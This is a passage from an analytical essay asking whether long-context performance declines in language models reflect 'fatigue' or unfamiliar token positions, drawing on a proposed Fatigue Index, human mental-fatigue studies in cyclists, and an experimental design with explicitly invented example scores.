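Most of the tests used OPT-2.7B, an older model from Meta, which wrote 27,405 answers to questions from three datasets. Over whole answers, the rank correlation between the index and the amount of repetition was between 0.82 and 0.86, where 1 would mean that both put the answers in the same order. Over the first 20 tokens, it was only about 0.4. (The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.94, which is higher than any in its tables.)

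The tests of context length used prompts of only 192 to 1,446 tokens, and no answer was longer than 120 tokens, so positions absent from training are not the obvious cause of any decline. If the index measured a condition that continued work causes, it would be good evidence for a failure that unfamiliarity doesn't explain.

The way the index rises makes that interpretation doubtful. It jumps within the first five tokens, when the model has hardly written anything, and then climbs slowly towards about 0.94. The drift penalty makes an early rise almost inevitable because it measures distance from the model's own starting point. It starts at zero and rises as soon as the model moves on to another word, even when the answer is going well. Marwah and colleagues also smooth the index over five tokens, which may affect the shape of the early rise.

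The attention penalty at least partly measures dispersion. With the longest prompts, the share of attention on the first 64 tokens was already close to zero when the answer began. Those tokens also include the start of the text, where attention sinks usually form, so the penalty may partly reflect changes in the sink.

This penalty has the largest weight in the index, but on its own it did worse than chance at identifying repetitive answers. The team tested how well each signal picked out the most repetitive quarter of the answers to one dataset, using AUROC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The full index scored 0.976, entropy alone 0.954 and drift alone 0.929. Attention alone scored 0.307, which means that answers with less attention on the prompt tended to be less repetitive. Marwah and colleagues keep the penalty's large weight because they expect attention to reflect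 how well a model follows instructions, which this test did not measure.

Entropy alone did nearly as well as the full index, but repetitive text is easy to predict, so low entropy and repetition tend to occur together. Marwah and colleagues acknowledge this overlap.

The healthy range for entropy is also questionable. If the team used natural logarithms, as is usual, the range's lower limit of 3.8 corresponds to an even choice among about 45 possible next tokens. A model confidently giving a correct answer would have much lower entropy. All nine models the team compared had average entropies below the range. Llama 2 13B Chat had the lowest average, 0.31, and kept producing stock refusals. The paper calls this "safety fatigue", but a model can produce a stock refusal at the start of a conversation.

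An earlier version of the index used a healthy range of 1.5 to 3.0, which doesn't overlap with the later one. *Chatsparent* (Marwah, Pallagani and colleagues, 2026) describes a demonstration system that displays this earlier version while a model writes and can intervene when the index gets too high. On a single test question, reinserting the prompt, rebuilding the context at intervals, adjusting the temperature and pausing for self-checks each lowered the average index from 0.36 to between 0.31 and 0.34. The results don't show whether the answer improved. Some of the decrease could follow from how the index is defined, since reinserting the prompt tends to increase attention on it and adjusting the temperature moves entropy towards a target.

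Marwah and colleagues don't claim to have found tiredness in a model. They call the term an "intentional analogy" and describe the index as a correlational indicator that doesn't directly measure an internal mechanism. The index may well be useful for detecting repetitive output, the main use they claim to have validated.

Unfamiliar positions still don't explain repetition at ordinary lengths, but the index doesn't identify its cause. The cause may be a process like self-conditioning, in which each repeated phrase makes another more likely. A simple control would be to give the model human-written answers one token at a time and calculate the index as it processes them. If the index rose just as quickly, the rise would come from moving through a text, not from deterioration.

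### When "distribution shift" explains too much

A defender of the unfamiliarity explanation could argue that it covers all of these cases. Training texts seldom contain a hundred wrong sums in a row, a very long input has more competing tokens than most training texts, and people rarely write the same sentence over and over. The blank space that harmed small models could also count as unfamiliar content.

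Veličković and colleagues allow for an even broader definition, in which an input is unfamiliar to an attention head if it exceeds the largest problem that head handled in training, even if the model trained on much longer texts. This definition is reasonable, but that size is hard to establish for a head in a large model, so after any failure one could simply suppose that the input had exceeded it. In the broadest sense, almost every prompt is unfamiliar, because that exact text never occurred in training. No experiment could count against a hypothesis this flexible.

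The unfamiliarity hypothesis can be falsified only if its defenders specify before the experiment which variable has shifted. That variable could be position, distance, total length, the number of close competitors or something in the model's internal state, and changing one, as Tang and colleagues did with position, doesn't necessarily change the others. If the hypothesis is about distance, it doesn't explain a failure at familiar distances, however strange the text is in other ways.

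Explanations based on unfamiliarity also have to specify the training distribution. For example, a distance of 20,000 tokens was absent from the earlier stage of Llama 3.1's training but present in the later one, so whether it counts as unfamiliar depends on the stage. It also depends on whether one counts every pair of tokens at that distance or only pairs where the earlier token helps to predict the later one. These counts have to come from the training data, because it would be circular to infer that a distance was rare only from the model's failure at it.

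Finally, the hypothesis needs an expected effect size, because almost any departure from the training data could change performance a little. One could be based on An and colleagues' training experiment, in which both models needed about 100 billion token pairs at a distance of 1,280 to reach that effective length. A third model with a different mix of document lengths should then need about the same number. If it needed five times as many, position frequency would not be the main factor. Similarly, if rare distances cause most of a 30-point drop, a repair such as STRING, which replaces them with familiar ones, should recover more than 15 points, provided that it does no damage of its own.

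A version of the unfamiliarity hypothesis based on distance doesn't explain self-conditioning, because it predicts no difference between the flawless and faulty histories in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. It could still explain why smaller models got worse over 100 turns with a flawless history, but only if the distances involved were rare in their training data. For most commercial models, only the developers can check this.

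## Does unfamiliarity with long inputs rule out fatigue?

Unfamiliar positions cause some long-context failures. Whether this rules out fatigue as a contributing cause of those failures depends on how the experimenters removed them and on what counts as fatigue.

### The argument for ruling it out

The best argument has two premises:

1. If strain caused a decline, the decline would remain as long as the model did the same work.
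2. Familiar positions or suitable training remove the decline, although the model does the same work.

If both premises are true, strain did not cause the decline. The main evidence for the second premise is STRING, a method An and colleagues used to improve scores on long texts by changing only the position numbers. Gains from long-context training also seem to support that premise.

The second premise is only partly true. STRING recovered only part of the lost performance, and on some tasks it barely helped. Attention dispersion could account for the remaining failures, but nothing in the argument rules out strain as their cause. The partial repair supports only the narrower conclusion that strain by itself did not cause the part of the decline that STRING reversed.

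The first premise depends on what "the same work" means. STRING leaves the number of tokens and comparisons unchanged, but a token at a rare distance might do more damage than one at a common distance, just as an hour of hard work tires people more than an hour of easy work. STRING would then reduce the strain without reducing the number of tokens. This view is coherent, but accepting it means accepting most of the unfamiliarity hypothesis, because the amount of harm would then depend on the tokens' positions.

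The first premise is much weaker when the repair is training. Training changes the weights, so the same text goes through a different system, which may be less prone to strain.

The argument also assumes that whatever removes a decline must have removed its cause, which isn't always true. Wang, Chen and Zhao (2026), in *The effects of brain endurance training on physical endurance performance*, mention an experiment in which caffeine, used to counter mental fatigue, shortened the time people needed for a 20-kilometre ride, though a lack of caffeine had not caused their fatigue. A change in position numbers could in principle offset strain in the same way. But if it worked by making the model better at everything, it should also help on short inputs, where position interpolation makes performance worse.

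### Human fatigue also responds to training

A gain from training doesn't show that the earlier decline wasn't fatigue, because training also reduces declines caused by fatigue in people. Mental fatigue in endurance athletes is a useful comparison, since researchers can give the same tiring work to people with different training and compare the results.

Martin, Staiano and colleagues (2016), in *Superior Inhibitory Control and Resistance to Mental Fatigue in Professional Road Cyclists*, tested 11 professional and 9 recreational cyclists, all men. On one visit, the cyclists spent 30 minutes on a version of the Stroop task, in which colour words appear in coloured ink. They had to press the button for the ink colour, or for the word if the ink was red. On another visit, they looked at a black cross for 10 minutes. After each task, they rode as far as they could in 20 minutes.

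The recreational cyclists averaged 226 watts and covered 11.8 kilometres after looking at the cross, but after the Stroop task they averaged 216 watts, about 4% less, and covered 11.4 kilometres. The professionals averaged 326 watts after the cross and 323 after the Stroop task, which was not a significant difference, and covered 14.8 kilometres both times. They found the Stroop task about as mentally demanding as the recreational cyclists did and gave more correct answers, so they hadn't saved energy by trying less hard.

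This comparison can't show that training made the professionals resistant, because the two groups differed in many ways. Martin and colleagues say genes, training and lifestyle could all have contributed. Only ten professionals completed the rides, and the 30-minute mental task was short for research on mental fatigue, where tasks often last 90 to 180 minutes. Serious cyclists aren't always resistant, either. In *Mental fatigue impairs time trial performance in sub-elite under 23 cyclists*, Filipas, Gallo and colleagues (2019) found that 30 minutes of the Stroop task harmed the performance of ten young competitive riders. André, Audiffren and Englert (2025), in *Brain endurance training as a strategy for reducing mental fatigue*, describe the evidence for endurance athletes' resilience as mixed.

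Randomised trials give better evidence about training. In brain endurance training, people do demanding mental tasks in addition to their physical training. *Brain Endurance Training improves endurance and cognitive performance in road cyclists* (Staiano, Marcora and colleagues, 2023) reports two trials, with 26 and 24 male cyclists in the analysis. Everyone trained five times a week for six weeks. After each session, half did 30 to 60 minutes of mental tasks (always 30 in the second trial), while the others listened to neutral sounds for the same time.

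On each testing day, the cyclists rode once while fresh and once while tired. Between the two rides, they did 30 minutes of the Stroop task and, in the second trial, an hour of cycling as well. The table shows how much performance improved over the six weeks.

| Trial | Test | State | With mental training | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Time to exhaustion at 80% of peak power | Fresh | 11.4% | 3.4% |
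| First | Time to exhaustion at 65% of peak power | Tired | 17.1% | 2.8% |
| Second | Power over 5 minutes | Fresh | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Second | Power over 20 minutes | Tired | 5.5% | 1.6% |

The advantage of mental training was larger in the tired state in both trials, and in the 5-minute test it was not statistically significant. But the tired tests were also longer and less intense, so tiredness may not explain the larger gains. In the first trial, the cyclists rested for 30 minutes after the Stroop task, which could have reduced their mental fatigue before the second ride. The paper also says that the Stroop task felt less demanding after mental training, but the printed ratings for the first trial rise from 46 to 69, perhaps because someone swapped the labels.

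The review by Wang and colleagues that mentions the caffeine experiment found similar but uncertain results across a larger set of 12 experiments on brain endurance training. People who had the training outperformed the controls by 0.82 standard deviations when tested after a mentally tiring task. Leaving out the first cycling trial, which had the largest effect, reduces this to 0.55. Without a tiring task beforehand, the difference was 0.73, but this estimate was so uncertain that the true value could be zero. The analysis could not confirm that the benefit of training depends on whether people did a tiring task first.

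Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of brain endurance training on cognitive function, physical performance*, pooled 11 studies with 441 people and found a smaller gain in physical performance, 0.48 standard deviations. They point out that training that builds resistance to mental fatigue should help most when people are already fatigued. They found that the effects appeared larger in that state, but rated the certainty of the evidence on performance as low.

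Cyclists who improve with training may still have been tired before it. Similarly, a language model's higher score after long-context training doesn't rule out fatigue before that training.

A defender of the exclusion argument might cite models that improved after training only on short texts. Their lack of practice with long runs makes a comparison with athletes less natural, but may not rule it out. Martin and colleagues suggest that physical training could make people more resistant to mental fatigue. If so, resistance wouldn't have to come from practice at the tiring task. This is speculation, and at most it keeps the possibility open.

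The comparison with athletes can explain the evidence from training, but not the evidence from positions that STRING provides. STRING involves neither training nor rest, so it can't have made the model more tolerant.

### Training history and what triggers a failure

The philosopher Fred Dretske distinguished between triggering and structuring causes. *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior* uses the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse is the triggering cause of the cursor's movement. The hardware and programming are the structuring causes, because they are why moving the mouse moves the cursor instead of, say, changing the volume. Similarly, cold air triggers the heating only because someone wired the thermostat to respond that way.

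A model's training history is a structuring cause. It explains why the model tends to respond badly to a distance of 100,000 tokens, but the model had this tendency before anyone gave it a long input, so something in the run has to trigger the failure. Even if a model failed because long texts were rare in its training, the trigger could still be a large distance or the effects of earlier processing.

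In recurrent models, the two kinds of cause are compatible. Training on short texts is the structuring cause of the failure, and the state that a long text produces triggers it.

With RoPE, the trigger may be only the distance between the question and the fact needed to answer it. Skipping position numbers and renumbering a text both change this distance without changing the model's training, so both test what triggers the failure. If renumbering restores a model's performance, the distances triggered the failure, and the amount of earlier text mattered mainly because it increased them.

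Critics of Dretske object that structuring causes explain why a type of internal state leads to a type of movement, but not why it does so on a particular occasion. That limitation matters little here, because training data should explain why a model often fails at rare distances, and the details of the run can explain why the model got one answer wrong and the next right.

Given this distinction, training history alone can't rule out strain, but a test that changes the positions within the run could still provide evidence against it.

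### When two causes work together

Evidence for one cause isn't necessarily evidence against another. Fischer's *Three Concepts of Actual Causation* discusses effects with several contributing causes, where preventing the effect requires a separate intervention on each cause. If rare distances and strain both contribute to a failure in this way, some of the failure will remain after renumbering alone, or after a fresh start at the same rare distances.

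Even if renumbering removed the whole decline, strain might still have contributed to it. Strain might do harm only when a rare distance has already weakened the model's attention to the relevant fact, in which case removing the rare distances would also prevent the harm from strain. Similarly, if a driver crashes only when she is tired and the road is icy, salting the road prevents all the crashes, even though tiredness contributed to every earlier one.

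Unlike the reply about training, this reply is consistent with the results of tests that change only positions. But it shows only that strain is possible. Other causes could explain any failures that remain after renumbering, and there is direct evidence for several of them.

The version in which strain acts only at rare distances can also be tested, because it predicts that a model with no earlier work should do well at those distances. The experiments with masked filler and skipped positions suggest that this prediction is wrong, since models did worse on short problems even though earlier text could not influence them. However, the artificial gap in these inputs probably caused much of the loss, so this version hasn't been refuted yet.

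### Three meanings of fatigue

Whether unfamiliarity excludes fatigue also depends on how much the word "fatigue" implies.

| Meaning of "fatigue" | Does unfamiliarity exclude it? |
|---|---|
| Performance declines as the input gets longer | Irrelevant: any cause will do |
| Earlier work produces a state that harms later work | Leaves it open |
| Such a state also affects other tasks and recovers with rest | Excludes it if unfamiliarity is the whole explanation |

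Marwah and colleagues base their Fatigue Index on a definition that is close to the weakest meaning of fatigue, because it requires no particular cause. They list positional encodings among the sources of fatigue, because RoPE without scaling makes distant text harder to recall. Under this definition, unfamiliar positions are one cause of fatigue, so finding them can't show that fatigue was absent.

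Such a weak meaning covers declines that nobody would ordinarily call fatigue. A road sign gets harder to read from further away, but not because the reader's eyes are getting tired. The definition can also miss real fatigue, which doesn't always show up as a decline on the tiring task itself. Martin and colleagues' recreational cyclists got faster at the Stroop task during the first ten minutes and did not become significantly less accurate, yet they rode more slowly afterwards.

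Research on people usually defines fatigue as a state that earlier work brings on. Zheng and colleagues, for example, define mental fatigue as a state that results from long and demanding mental activity. Whether unfamiliarity rules out such a state in a language model depends on what is unfamiliar. A large distance between two tokens is not a state of the model, and an experimenter can create it without any earlier work. If large distances explain the whole decline, then the decline is not fatigue in this sense. But in a recurrent model, the unfamiliar thing is the state that earlier text produced, so the same failure can be described as both unfamiliarity and fatigue.

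If fatigue means any state that earlier processing produces and that worsens later performance, the term covers too much. A model that has just read an instruction to answer in French is in such a state, because it will do worse on a test that expects English. To count as fatigue, the harm should depend on how much work the model has done, not just on what the text said.

The most demanding meaning also requires fatigue to affect other activities and to pass with rest, as people expect of ordinary tiredness. The cycling experiments test the first requirement, since the Stroop task is unrelated to cycling. Even in people, mental fatigue doesn't affect every activity. *The Effects of Mental Fatigue Induced by the Stroop Test* reports no significant effect on athletes' resistance exercise, although the athletes had found the Stroop task mentally demanding. *Drive in Sports* notes that tasks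 of less than 30 minutes had not been found to harm later exercise, although they can harm mental performance. A reasonable definition should therefore require fatigue to affect some other tasks, but not all of them.

If unfamiliar distances fully explained a model's decline, the model should perform a new task whose parts are close together as well after a long text as at the start of a run. Waiting shouldn't help with the old task, because it doesn't make any distance more familiar. A pure unfamiliarity explanation therefore rules out fatigue in its most demanding sense. If unfamiliarity explains only part of the decline, the rest could still be fatigue in that sense.

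Any theory of fatigue in current language models has trouble accounting for rest. A model computes nothing between one token and the next, so an hour's pause leaves the text and the stored results unchanged. Clearing the window is more like handing the job to someone else with the same training than giving a tired worker a break.

### An experiment that varies work, positions and training

A single experiment could test how the causes combine by varying all three factors independently. It would start by training two copies of one model on the same number of tokens. One copy would get mostly 8,000-token sequences and a few 128,000-token sequences, so that long distances are rare. The other would get many more of the long sequences.

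Both copies would then solve the same short problems, each with some facts followed by a question. Half of the problems would come at the start of a run, and the other half would follow 60,000 tokens of completed exercises. With RoPE, putting exercises before a problem doesn't change the distances between the problem's tokens.

The experimenter would set the distance between the facts and the question by skipping either 2,000 or 60,000 position numbers. The smaller distance is common in both copies' training, but the larger one is rare for the copy trained mostly on short texts. Both conditions contain a gap, so a general difficulty with gaps would lower all the scores, not just those at rare distances. A larger gap might still be stranger than a small one, so it would be worth testing several sizes.

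The exercises need new position numbers too. With ordinary numbering, most of them would be at rare distances from the question, even in the condition meant to combine a lot of work with common positions. The experimenter could reuse a range of common distances for the exercises, as STRING does, and keep those distances the same in every condition.

The scores in the next table are invented. The first number in each cell is the score of the copy trained mostly on short inputs, and the second is the score of the copy trained on more long inputs. "Rare" means rare in the first copy's training.

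| Earlier work | Positions | Unfamiliarity only | Strain only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Common | 90 → 90 | 90 → 90 | 90 → 90 |
| None | Rare | 60 → 85 | 90 → 90 | 75 → 85 |
| Much | Common | 90 → 90 | 60 → 75 | 80 → 85 |
| Much | Rare | 60 → 85 | 60 → 75 | 50 → 75 |

An ordinary long-context test compares the top row with the bottom one. After short training, the score falls from 90 to 60 whether the only cause is unfamiliarity or strain. The middle rows distinguish the two, because unfamiliarity lowers the score at rare positions even without earlier work, while strain lowers it after much work even at common positions.

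Training helps in all three patterns, so an improvement in the bottom row is weak evidence about the cause. Changes in the other rows are more informative. If unfamiliarity is the only cause, long training raises the score for rare positions with no earlier work from 60 to 85 and changes nothing at common positions. If strain is the only cause and training builds tolerance, long training raises the score for common positions after much work from 60 to 75 and changes nothing when there is no earlier work. Wang and colleagues recommend much the same design for future studies of athletes, with researchers planning in advance to test whether training changes the difference between fresh and tired performance.

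The last column shows why one repair can be misleading when each cause does more harm in the presence of the other. After short training, renumbering raises the score after much work from 50 to 80, recovering 30 of the 40 points lost. Removing the earlier work while positions stay rare recovers 25 points. These gains add up to 55 points, more than the 40 lost, so the gain from renumbering is not strong evidence that positions cause most of the failure.

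The size of this combined effect is

(loss from rare positions after much work) − (loss from rare positions without work)

In the last column, the combined effect is (80 − 50) − (90 − 75), or 15 points after short training. It is zero in the other two columns. The effect remains when losses are measured as proportions instead of points. If rare positions and earlier work each removed a fixed share of the correct answers, the score with both would be about 67, well above 50.

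With 1,000 separate problems in each condition, the standard error of the combined effect would be about 2.6 points, so an effect of 15 points would be easy to detect. Studies of athletes can rarely measure such differences well, because each has only a few dozen people. But comparing the effects of training would also require several copies of the model with each kind of training, because two copies can differ by chance however many problems they solve.

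The experiment would also detect strain that acts only at rare positions. The scores after short training would then be 90 in the first three rows and 60 in the last. Renumbering would restore the last score to 90, as it would if unfamiliarity alone were the cause, but the model would also score 90 at rare positions when it had done no earlier work.

### Keeping earlier text from distracting the model

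If a model scored lower after working through many exercises at positions common in training, that alone would not establish strain. The exercises would still be in the context window, where they would compete for attention and their content might influence the answer.

The simplest precaution is to choose exercises that have little in common with the test problems. If the problems involve adding prices, the exercises could be about grammar and contain no numbers. All the answers to the exercises should be correct, since wrong answers in the text can make further errors more likely.

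The experimenter can write these answers instead of the model. In an ordinary transformer, the same tokens at the same positions leave the same stored results, apart from rounding, whether the model wrote them or received them. Any strain must therefore depend on the tokens the model has processed, not on an additional effort of writing them.

Replacing the exercises with neutral prose of the same length would show whether exercises do more harm than other text. This comparison could detect strain that depends on the kind of work, but not strain that every token causes equally. Exercises may also be more distracting than prose, even when their subject is unrelated.

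Masking the earlier exercises can reduce distraction, but the test is informative only if strain can still affect the answer. Hiding the exercises from the whole problem would block every route for strain, so a score as high as one without earlier work would be no evidence about strain. A better mask would keep the exercises visible while the model reads the facts and hide them only from the question and the answer. Any remaining drop in score must then have come through the stored results for the facts. The experimenter should leave the first few tokens of the run visible, because many attention heads use them as a sink.

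That still leaves the possibility that the exercises distracted the model while it was reading the facts. An experimenter could test this by processing each exercise in a separate run with an empty window, then placing all the stored results before the problem. The model would work on the problem with the same exercises and the same number of competing tokens, but no exercise would have come at the end of a long run. If the score were as low as after one continuous run, the presence of the exercises would explain the loss. A higher score would suggest that something had built up during the continuous run.

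The combined results would also be unusual input, because each separate run has its own first tokens and the problem would come after many attention sinks instead of one. Before drawing conclusions, the experimenter would have to check that the model handles this arrangement when there are only a few exercises, and perhaps train both copies on it.
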